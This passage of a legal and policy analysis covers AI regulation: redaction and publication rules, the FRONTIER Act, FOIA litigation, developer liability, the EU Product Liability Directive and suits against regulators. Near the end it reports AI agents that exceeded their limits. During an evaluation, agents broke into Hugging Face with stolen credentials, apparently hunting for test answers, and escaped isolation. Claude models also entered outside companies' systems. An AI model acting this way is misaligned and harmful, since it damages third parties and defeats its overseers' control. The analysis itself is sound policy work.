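- **Redaction with reasons.** Whoever removes a passage says what kind of information it contained and why it has to stay secret. A reader can then tell a missing password from a missing test result.
- **Review of redactions.** Someone without a stake in the result reads the full text and can order the publication of passages that do not qualify.
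- **Closed briefings.** Legislators see classified material, but they cannot tell voters what they learned, and most lack staff who can judge it. Briefings work best when members can compare them with a public summary and object if the two conflict.
- **Inspectors general.** These internal watchdogs can read secret files and publish unclassified findings. They are vulnerable to the president, as the dismissals of January 2025 showed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president cannot dismiss its head.
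- **Protected whistleblowers.** An employee may be the only person who knows that a published summary is false. Federal staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to a reporter. The statute should protect employees of developers and private assessors too.

None of these tools helps much if officials fail to publish. De Mooy proposes that a missed report should trigger notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated lapses should make the power itself expire unless legislators renew it. Expiry suits a power to choose which companies get early access, but it would be too dangerous for a power to stop harmful models, because officials could make that power lapse by not filing reports.

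### What redaction can hide

Redaction can mislead a reader even when every published sentence is true. Suppose Larkspur publishes a redacted report that rates its model's risk of causing a catastrophe as low, partly because staff monitor what the model does. An outside reviewer reads the full version and agrees that the risk is low, but only because the model is not yet capable enough to do much harm.

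The public version also leaves out the full version's examples of the monitoring failing to catch bad behaviour. Someone who read only the public version would trust one of the main safeguards too much, and might still trust it when Larkspur released a more capable model.

In a second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This may well be a sound reason, since a faster race would make every regulator's job harder. But the redactions leave readers with little means of testing METR's conclusion.

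Readers could not tell from a list of redactions with reasons that monitoring was weak, because examples of monitoring failures and successes can both be listed as "security-sensitive examples". The reviewer who has read everything should also have to say publicly whether the missing material would make a reasonable reader more worried, less worried or neither. This would not reveal any secret method, and a reviewer who got it wrong could be caught later, when the material became less sensitive.

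### The FRONTIER Act's publication rules

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires developers to publish much more than the regulator. The Under Secretary must publish a list of large developers, as well as decisions on whether to raise the coverage thresholds and the reasons for them. The Commerce Secretary must publish final emergency orders, but not provisional ones. Neither official has to publish reasons for licensing a private assessor or revoking its licence, although choosing assessors would be the regulator's most important routine task.

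The main public evidence about the most powerful models would come from the independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must assess a very large developer at least every six months and send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer must post a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the report on its website.

The developer therefore writes the summary of its own assessment. The refusal letters show how companies handle that task, and the bill does not expressly penalise a misleading summary. The IVO should write the summary instead. Its lead assessor must already certify that the full report omits nothing material, and the bill could require the same certification for the public version.

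Developers may redact an IVO's report only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy. They must describe and justify each redaction. The ground for risk-prevention mechanisms could cover almost anything in a safety assessment, including evidence that a safeguard does not work. Congress should limit it to details that would help someone defeat the safeguard.

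If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the full report in private. This is a useful check, but journalists, researchers and customers cannot ask for a review. The bill also does not say what happens if the review finds that a redaction went too far. The Attorney General could probably sue, because the developer must publish a copy with only proper redactions, but a deadline for posting a corrected version would be faster. The review also does not cover the yearly compliance audits or developers' own reports on new models, where redactions need a reason but do not have to be necessary.

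A more serious gap is that the public may not learn promptly of problems found between regular reports. Suppose an IVO finds a developer's safeguards adequate on 1 January and discovers on 1 February that they no longer work. The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days, but the duty to publish covers only regular reports. The next regular report could arrive as late as 1 July and reach the public at the end of that month. Customers could therefore rely for almost six months on a finding that the IVO had withdrawn. The developer should have to post a notice as soon as a published finding no longer holds.

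The public could not get the missing report through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, because the bill exempts from FOIA all IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials sent to the Under Secretary. Under FOIA, anyone can request federal records, and agencies must normally release whatever part of a record is not exempt. The law already protects trade secrets, confidential business information and properly classified material, so the bill's blanket exemption mainly protects material that is none of these. Supporters could argue that developers will speak more freely to assessors if nobody can request the files, but developers would have to give IVOs access in any case.

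The bill's FOIA exemption may also be badly drafted. Since 2009, a new law that withholds records has had to cite the particular paragraph of FOIA that permits such exceptions, and the bill cites only the section. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore fails, though a court might uphold it because Congress's intention is obvious. Congress should delete the exemption and rely on FOIA's ordinary ones.

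Incident reports would be confidential too. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and from 2028 the Under Secretary must send Congress and the president an anonymized yearly summary. Because there are so few frontier developers, keeping a company anonymous may require leaving out details of what went wrong. Members of the public can submit reports, but the Under Secretary is only required to read those from developers. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, so an employee who reported an incident that the company had concealed would have to look to other laws for protection.

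The GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs: how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence from the AI industry. This is a good check on assessors who depend on their customers, especially because the GAO does not answer to the Commerce Secretary. But because even independent assessors can do poor work, Congress should also ask the GAO to check a sample of past assessments each year against what later happened.

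### The lawsuit over the federal model review

The federal review under Executive Order 14409 carries no specific duty to publish. De Mooy notes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop issuing public reports on its assessments. Outsiders then had to rely on FOIA requests.

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the companies involved. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster processing, arguing that new models would pass through the review before the records arrived. It said it wanted only the procedure around the classified tests and thresholds, not the tests or thresholds themselves.

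The government sent 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that this revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records, despite an agreement reached in September.

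The refusal came with an index of the records. Bot Mutiny reports that the framework is only seven pages long and dates from 31 July. The record the government cites on legal authority is a May draft of the executive order, which it withholds as privileged advice. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government says those names come from confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names, but it does not explain why outsiders cannot read the criteria for choosing the partners.

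As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. The judge can read the records in private, and the government must justify each exemption it claims. The August remark that "unclassified" did not mean public should help Protect Democracy, because the national-security exemption covers only properly classified material. But judges usually accept officials' predictions of harm to national security, and the government has claimed other exemptions for the same seven pages.

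Even a successful effort to get records under FOIA would be slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that FOIA backlogs reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process simple requests. At the 2026 pace, a frontier developer could release two or three models in that time. An AI statute should therefore require the regulator to publish its procedures before using them on any model, and should protect companies from any adverse consequence of ignoring a rule that officials have kept secret.

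## Setting the developer's liability after certification

A hospital may learn from the certification file exactly why a model's safeguards failed, but it still bears the cost of the attack unless the law makes someone else pay. The developer is the obvious candidate because it built the model and earned money from it. Legislators must therefore decide how much a certificate should protect a developer in court. Few developers will apply for a voluntary certificate if it offers too little protection, but too much protection removes a financial reason to fix dangers that the regulator never tested for.

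### What a certificate can change

The most generous option for developers is full protection, where nobody can sue over a certified product. Michigan gave drug companies something close to this from 1996 to 2024. If the FDA had approved a drug and its label, patients generally could not sue the manufacturer unless it had deceived or bribed the agency.

A second option is to shift the burden of proof. Texas and Colorado, for example, presume that a product meeting certain government safety standards is not defective, and leave the victim to prove otherwise. In a negligence case, the victim already has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, so such a presumption adds little unless the statute also demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Legislators could instead make uncertified developers prove that they took reasonable care. That would reward certification without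 making it harder for people injured by a certified model to prove their case.

Under the ordinary American rule, the certificate is evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Following a regulation helps a company's defense but doesn't settle the case, because regulations usually set a minimum standard.

Finally, the certificate can leave the developer's liability unchanged. This happens automatically under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Evidence of care, including a certificate, therefore doesn't help the company.

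### Scherer's two tracks

Under Scherer's proposal, certification determines which kind of liability applies. If a certified system causes harm, the victim has to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. Scherer calls this a partial compliance defence because it limits the developer's liability without removing it.

Uncertified systems carry strict liability, which is also joint and several. The victim can recover the whole loss from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system, and that company then has to sue the others for their shares. If an uncertified AI agent injures a patient at a chain of clinics, and the start-up that supplied it has since gone bankrupt, the chain may owe the full amount. Scherer expects this liability to make distributors and operators examine uncertified systems closely. Many would probably refuse to buy them, so a certificate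 would help a developer attract customers as well as defend itself in court.

Modifying a certified model can move a company from negligence to strict liability. Suppose Larkspur sells a certified model to a software company, which retrains it to handle medical records and supplies it to hospitals without getting a new certificate. If the retrained model harms a patient, Larkspur is still liable only for negligence, while the software company and the hospitals face strict liability. Scherer suggests that a developer should lose its protection if it sells through a distributor without a contract forbidding modifications. This rule works for a finished product such as a self-driving car but suits frontier models badly, because many business customers buy them to adapt them, and no contract can control what strangers do with published weights.

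Scherer's proposal exempts developers from strict liability for pre-certification tests that follow the agency's rules, though a victim could still sue them for negligence. It also presumptively excludes systems that were already in commercial use twelve months before the law passed from the whole scheme, including strict liability, but the agency could set up a separate review for any that looked dangerous.

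If every company involved with a certified system is insolvent, a victim who has won a negligence suit can claim the unpaid amount from a fund. The agency runs the fund and pays for it from its fees or money from Congress. People harmed by uncertified systems can't use it, although some companies that skip certification will be small and short of money. Scherer doesn't explain the difference. The best justification is that a public body has vouched only for the certified system.

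The fund also has a practical weakness. The victim must first prove that a bankrupt company was negligent, which may be hard to do if its engineers have left and its records are gone. The American fund for vaccine injuries pays without proof of negligence, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. An AI fund could also pay without such proof for harm caused by certified systems, but unless awards were capped, it would need far more money than Scherer's version.

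### What the certificate is worth to Larkspur

Suppose an attack using Larkspur's model would cost its victims $500 million. For $4 million a year, Larkspur could employ a team to watch for unfamiliar kinds of misuse, which would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average the team would prevent $10 million of harm a year, more than twice its cost. But the regulator's tests measure only how well the safeguards block known attacks, so Larkspur can pass them without the team.

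Without a certificate, Larkspur faces strict liability. If it has no team, it can expect to pay $15 million a year (3 percent of $500 million). With the team, it can expect to pay $5 million to victims and $4 million in costs, or $9 million in total, so it hires the team.

If Larkspur has a certificate, victims have to prove negligence. Suppose they would win one case in five if Larkspur had no team, and none if it had one. Larkspur can expect to pay $3 million a year without the team, which is less than the team costs. The certificate saves Larkspur $6 million a year, so Larkspur will apply for one as long as the fees, testing and delay cost less than that. The victims' expected losses rise from $5 million a year to $15 million.

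| Liability for the model | Yearly cost without the team | Yearly cost with the team | Larkspur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | $0 | $4 million | No team |
| Negligence, victims win one case in five | $3 million | $4 million | No team |
| Negligence, victims win half their cases | $7.5 million | $4 million | Team |
| Strict liability | $15 million | $9 million | Team |

The negligence rule works here only if victims of a careless Larkspur would win more than about 27 percent of their cases, the point at which expected damages reach $4 million. Victims will win less often if the certificate impresses jurors or if the developer's safety work is secret. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, overstates the problem of secrecy when it argues that victims cannot prove negligence if a few laboratories hold the evidence. Courts can order companies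 to hand over documents, although a victim first needs enough evidence to get that far. Publishing the certification file would therefore make negligence liability a better deterrent.

The example leaves out the benefits of certification. If the tests forced Larkspur to fix other faults, and this cut the chance of an attack by two percentage points, the certified model without a team would be as safe as the uncertified model with one. Limited liability is therefore easiest to defend where tests capture most of the danger, which they come much closer to doing for a heart valve than for a general-purpose model.

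Strict liability can also make developers too cautious. Herbosch, a law professor who thinks existing injury law needs only targeted changes for AI, singles out systems that largely benefit people who neither build nor use them (Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*). If a model finds flaws in hospital software, patients across the country benefit, but the developer collects only a subscription fee. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives little of the benefit may keep a useful model off the market, which affects patients in the same way as a wrongful refusal to certify it.

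### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

All of this assumes that Larkspur can pay. Suppose that its model could also contribute to a disaster costing $50 billion, and that Larkspur has assets of $2 billion. Better containment would cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. It would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it. But Larkspur can't lose more than $2 billion, so the containment would reduce its own expected losses by only $1 million a year. Larkspur won't pay for it, even under strict liability.

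A certificate would also give Larkspur little extra protection from liability for this disaster, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Scherer's main incentive to seek certification is therefore weakest for the largest harms. His fund would also do little for the victims. If it held $1 billion, they would recover at most $3 billion of their $50 billion in losses, or 6%.

Scherer mentions compulsory insurance as an alternative to his scheme, but it would work better as an addition. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect Larkspur's containment before setting a price. American nuclear operators have to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if any operator has a serious accident, which gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. Insurers would still cap their cover well below the cost of the worst disasters. Above that cap, the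 threat of a lawsuit deters a developer very little, and the legislature has to rely on a regulator that can refuse permission before release.

### Approved devices and approved drugs

The US Supreme Court held that FDA approval barred a patient's claim over a medical device in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but not a patient's claim over a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel during treatment for a blocked artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, partly over the catheter's design and labelling. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company, because a 1976 statute bars states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal requirements or add to them. A verdict against an approved design would in effect require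 a different design. Justice Antonin Scalia added, much as Scherer does, that a jury sees the patient injured by a device but not those it helped.

The protection depends on a thorough review. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full application for a high-risk device. In a quicker review, which took about 20 hours, the FDA mainly checked whether a device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Devices cleared that way do not get the same immunity, as The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains. Even after a full review, patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by selling a device that differed from the approved design.

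Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and was injected with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label had not warned strongly enough against that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from liability, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. No statute expressly displaced state claims over prescription drugs, and FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have met both federal and state requirements.

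The same reasoning should apply to AI. Developers can often add a filter or withdraw a feature within days, and certification is no good excuse for leaving a known danger in place. But if the statute forbids any change to a certified model without approval, a developer can fairly argue that the regulator stopped it from fixing the danger. The statute should therefore let developers make urgent safety repairs at once and seek approval afterwards.

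The evidence on safety is mixed. We can learn little from comparing devices with drugs, because the products and the FDA's reviews differ in too many other ways. Individual cases are more informative. In October 2007, Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, because it could fracture. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. The FDA had approved the wire as a change to an earlier product, without a new trial in patients, yet a federal judge cited *Riegel* in dismissing many of the lawsuits. Medtronic later settled thousands of claims for about $268 million. *Riegel* can't have caused the defect, because Medtronic had designed and withdrawn the wire before the Supreme Court ruled. But the case does show that full protection could cover a product that had not gone through the kind of review that justified it.

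Lawsuits have also uncovered dangers that a regulator missed. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal later studied documents from the litigation. They found that by April 2001 the company's own analysis had shown more deaths among patients taking the drug in two trials, and that Merck had not promptly given that analysis to the FDA. Full protection from liability would have prevented the lawsuits that produced those documents. But some suppliers stopped selling materials for medical implants in the early 1990s because they feared lawsuits over products they had not designed. Congress gave them special protection in 1998 to keep the materials available.

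Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes a rule that would keep much of the benefit of such suits. As The Regulatory Review describes it, a court would let a lawsuit proceed if it raised a risk that the regulator did not consider when it approved the product. A developer would then have good reason to tell the regulator about every danger it knew of, because it would lose its protection if it stayed silent.

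Her rule would work well against rushed certification. If the director stops Larkspur's tests after five weeks, Larkspur can still be sued over the risks that the other seven weeks of tests would have covered, so it has less to gain from pressing for an early decision. The rule does less for victims when the regulator considered a danger and carelessly accepted it. They would lose their claim against the developer and have at most a claim against the regulator or a private certifier. Developers might also send the regulator many vague warnings to widen their protection, so it should cover only risks that staff discussed specifically in the published decision.

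### American proposals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration wants to use existing liability law to achieve much of what safety regulation would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage on its own, or how careful its developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

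Some proposals would use certification to reduce this uncertainty. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for private certification of AI, gave the example of a jury having to reconstruct what the developer of a model for self-driving vehicles did about foreseeable risks a decade earlier. Fathom would let private bodies certify that a company meets a "heightened standard of care", MeriTalk reported. Certification would be optional, and a certified company would be treated as having met the standard of care in a negligence suit.

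California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom supported, took a similar approach. The state attorney general would have designated the certifying bodies. In an early version, a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

Freedman is right that juries judge old decisions badly, and written standards would help them. But a strong liability shield is dangerous when developers choose and pay the certifier. The more a certificate protects a developer in court, the more the developer will pay for one that is easy to get, unless the certifier also has to pay for its mistakes. If courts instead treated the certificate as evidence of care, jurors would still have a standard to apply, and a victim could argue that the certifier's tests were poor.

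Other proposals would make it easier to sue:

- The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm by their AI agents even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. A certificate offered only as proof of care would be irrelevant.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It covers those who operate AI agents as well as developers and includes criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
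- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that merely used the system could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
- A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability among the companies that supply them. A developer would not count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model.

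The AI LEAD Act handles business customers better than Scherer does. His rule can leave a business customer, such as a clinic, paying all the damages even when the developer could easily pay. Under the Act, the clinic would normally drop out of the case, but would stay in it if the developer had no money.

The Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, as Stan reported. The drafters need to specify whether the override covers injury claims. If they borrowed the wording of the medical-device statute, a court could read it as the Supreme Court did in *Riegel*, and victims would lose their state claims even though no legislator had openly proposed that.

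Even OpenAI has not asked for full protection from liability. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company's June 2026 blueprint for federal law accepts liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". But the paper also points out that the blueprint defines neither a severe risk nor a standard of care, so this commits OpenAI to very little. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing bills on testing and company liability for the new session.

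### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Under the directive, breaking safety rules hurts a developer more than following them helps it. A court must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but it can still find a compliant product defective. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect. Compliance exempts a company from liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if the law required a particular filter and that filter caused the damage.

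Under the directive, a court can order a developer to disclose evidence it holds, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Developers remain responsible for faults in their own updates, so they can't rely on a certificate for an older version.

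Companies have one important defence. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. AI developers will often try to use it, because researchers still understand little about why models behave as they do.

The directive's main limit is that only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. If criminals used Larkspur's model to lock a hospital's records, a patient injured as a result could sue, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own costs. Member states may set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of insolvent companies.

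### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications its customers use.

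Suppose Hugging Face sued for the cost of its investigation and repairs. Under ordinary negligence law, it would have to show that OpenAI ran the test carelessly. A California law in force since January 2026 would stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but the company could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and most of the costs here were probably staff time. The EU directive would not help, because Hugging Face is a company. An AI liability statute should therefore let victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion.

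On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and asked the court to stop a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

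California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count misleading statements or misled customers and reach a far larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. An order to change its practices would probably matter most.

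A certificate would not necessarily block a suit like California's against OpenAI. Scherer's two tracks cover claims for harm that AI causes, but much of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and a certificate should not protect a company that does that.

### Would Scherer's testing exemption have covered it?

OpenAI would probably have broken Scherer's proposed testing rules and faced strict liability. Scherer wants tests to take place in a closed environment. The agency might, for example, ban tests on networked computers or on systems above a certain level of computing power. OpenAI's models got round controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet, and the limit on computing power could exclude frontier models from testing altogether.

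Anthropic disclosed a clearer example the same summer. A third party's testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models entered the systems of three companies, according to WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026). A ban on networked tests would have removed the exemption. Under joint and several liability, the three companies could then have recovered damages from either Anthropic or the third party without working out which had made the mistake.

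But Scherer leaves the rules to the agency, and developers would press it to allow realistic tests, since testing a model on an empty network reveals little about its hacking ability. If the agency had required only the isolation methods that were standard in the industry, OpenAI might have followed the rules and still lost control of its agents. Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in the test, would then have had to prove negligence.

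Scherer is also inconsistent about when strict liability applies. In one passage he applies it to anyone who develops AI without a certificate, but in another only to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use". Under the narrower wording, OpenAI could argue that an experimental model was not on offer to anyone and so did not need the exemption. The statute should use the wider wording.

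The exemption should cover only harm to people and businesses that agreed to take part in the test, such as a contractor whose servers crash. Strict liability should apply as soon as the system affects anyone else. A test that stays inside a closed environment can't hurt outsiders, so the developer would need protection from their claims only if containment failed. Some developers might respond by running dangerous tests less often, which would deprive the regulator of evidence it needs. The regulator could prevent this by requiring those tests for certification.

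## Making the regulator and private certifiers answer for failed approvals

If an AI disaster bankrupts the developer, the victims will look for someone else to pay. They could sue the government that certified the model, the official who signed the certificate, or the private firm that assessed it. All three have much stronger legal protection than the developer. Some of that protection is justified, because a regulator that has to pay for bad approvals but not for bad refusals will reject too many models. But legislators can narrow the protection without removing it.

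### When victims can sue the US government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state for damages without its consent. The US government gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. People can sue it over injuries that its employees negligently cause, if a private person would be liable for the same conduct under local law. The act's most important exception for a safety regulator bars any claim based on a "discretionary function", even if an official abused the discretion.

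On 11 July 1973 a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 operated by the Brazilian airline Varig, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. Varig and many of the families sued the US government. They argued that its aviation regulator had carelessly certified a design that broke safety rules requiring waste bins that could contain a fire. A second lawsuit concerned a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas, killing four people. The regulator had certified the installation of the plane's petrol-burning cabin heater.

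Nothing in the records showed that an inspector had looked at the bin or the heater. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had fewer than 400 engineers, while the maker of a new wide-body jet might submit about 300,000 drawings, so the agency made manufacturers do the full inspection and spot-checked their work. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the exception barred both suits. The Court reasoned that choosing spot checks was a policy decision about how to use a small staff, as were engineers' decisions about how far to trust a manufacturer. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the agency's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it".

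Under *Varig* alone, an AI regulator could defend almost any gap in its testing as a choice about resources, but the Court limited that protection four years later.

Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, in May 1979. Within a month he had caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and for releasing the batch that contained his dose. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, rejecting the government's argument that the discretionary function exception to its liability covers everything a regulator does.

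Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion sets out a two-step test. The court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribes exactly what to do, the official has no discretion and the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it involved public policy, as the FAA's choice of how to use its engineers did.

Before licensing a polio vaccine, officials had to obtain the manufacturer's test data, examine the product and determine that it met the safety standards. The family could therefore sue if officials had issued the licence without the data, without making a determination, or after finding that the vaccine failed the standards. If officials had wrongly determined that the vaccine met the standards, the family's right to sue depended on whether that determination involved policy judgement, as the government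 said, or only applied objective scientific standards, as the family said. The justices left that question to the trial court.

The claim about the batch shows that an agency can also bind itself. Regulations allowed officials to test batches but did not require them to. The family alleged that the agency had adopted a firm policy of testing every batch and blocking those that failed. If so, an official who knowingly released a bad batch had no discretion to do so.

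Victims can therefore sue over the breach of a mandatory duty, but not over a policy judgement that turned out badly. The exception has mostly continued to shield aircraft certification from lawsuits. In *Holbrook v. United States*, decided more than 20 years after *Berkovitz*, a federal appeals court applied it to an inspector's original certification of an aircraft. In 2025, the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit over an FBI raid on the wrong house, but the exception still covers decisions involving "an element of judgment or choice", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States*.

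### Writing duties that victims can enforce

A drafter can use *Berkovitz* by writing specific steps into the statute in place of a general duty to certify only safe models. The statute could provide that the regulator "shall not certify" a frontier model until it has the complete results of every required test, the model has reached each numerical pass mark, and a named official has signed a finding on each safety standard.

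Suppose such a law requires twelve weeks of tests on Larkspur's model, which must block 99 percent of attacks to pass. The regulator certifies the model, and criminals then use it against a hospital.

| What went wrong | Does the exception bar the hospital's claim? |
|---|---|
| The director certified the model after five weeks of tests | No |
| The model blocked 96 percent of attacks and the director certified it anyway | No |
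| Staff miscounted the results and recorded 99 percent | Probably not, because counting involves no policy judgement |
| The model passed, but the director wrongly judged an unfamiliar risk to be acceptable | Probably |
| The regulator chose to repeat only a tenth of Larkspur's own tests, and the law let it choose | Yes |

These are the same minimum tests that would help a court review a certificate, so one clause could serve both purposes. But this kind of liability rule gives the agency a reason to avoid firm commitments. If a policy of testing every model exposes the government to lawsuits and a policy of testing models "as appropriate" does not, the agency's lawyers will prefer the vaguer policy. The statute should therefore list the most important steps and require the regulator to set the rest by rule. Staff may also complete the required steps and ignore a danger they don't cover,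 so the steps have to be a minimum.

Even if the hospital got past the exception, it would still have to show that the government owed it a duty under local law. In the Varig litigation, the trial judge thought California law imposed no such duty on someone who inspects and certifies aircraft, but the appeals court disagreed. The Tort Claims Act also bars claims arising from misrepresentation, and the government could argue that the hospital's claim is barred because it relied on a false certificate. The hospital would then have to prove that the missing seven weeks of tests would have revealed the weakness the criminals used.

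Congress could deal with all three problems by creating an express right to damages when the regulator skips a required step. If the regulator skipped a test, the court should presume the test would have found the fault unless the government proves otherwise. The government is better placed to settle this because it can run the missing test on the preserved model. Congress should also cap total damages, because taxpayers would otherwise insure every frontier developer against disasters costing tens of billions of dollars.

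Delegation weakens this remedy. In 1984, manufacturers employed many of the people who examined aircraft designs for the FAA. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Nunn (2020) argued in *Grounded* that the government might be liable if it knew that commercial pressure was guiding Boeing's instructions to its employees who did this work. A lawyer quoted in The Points Guy's *Why it's unlikely the FAA will be sued for the 737 MAX* cited a 2005 appeals ruling that the government can choose how to carry out a responsibility but has no discretion "to abdicate" it. But it would be hard to show that an agency has abdicated its responsibility if it reviews some of its delegates' work.

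The government would be further removed from a failed approval under the FRONTIER Act, because an independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a private licensee and the government doesn't normally answer for the negligence of independent firms. Victims could still sue the government over its decision to license the IVO. The bill requires the Under Secretary to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models. Under *Berkovitz*, the exception would not protect a licence issued without those findings, but it would probably protect a mistaken finding that the plan was adequate.

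### State liability in Europe

A member state must compensate people for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law that directly causes them loss, but only if the rule it broke was meant to give rights to individuals. That last condition can defeat a claim even when a regulator has plainly failed.

The European Court of Justice's *Paul and Others* (2004) concerned BVH, a small German bank. The German supervisor authorised the bank in 1987, although it never joined a deposit-guarantee scheme. The supervisor examined the bank's finances in 1991 and 1995 because the bank was in difficulty, but withdrew its authorisation only after a third examination in 1997. Peter Paul and two other customers lost their deposits.

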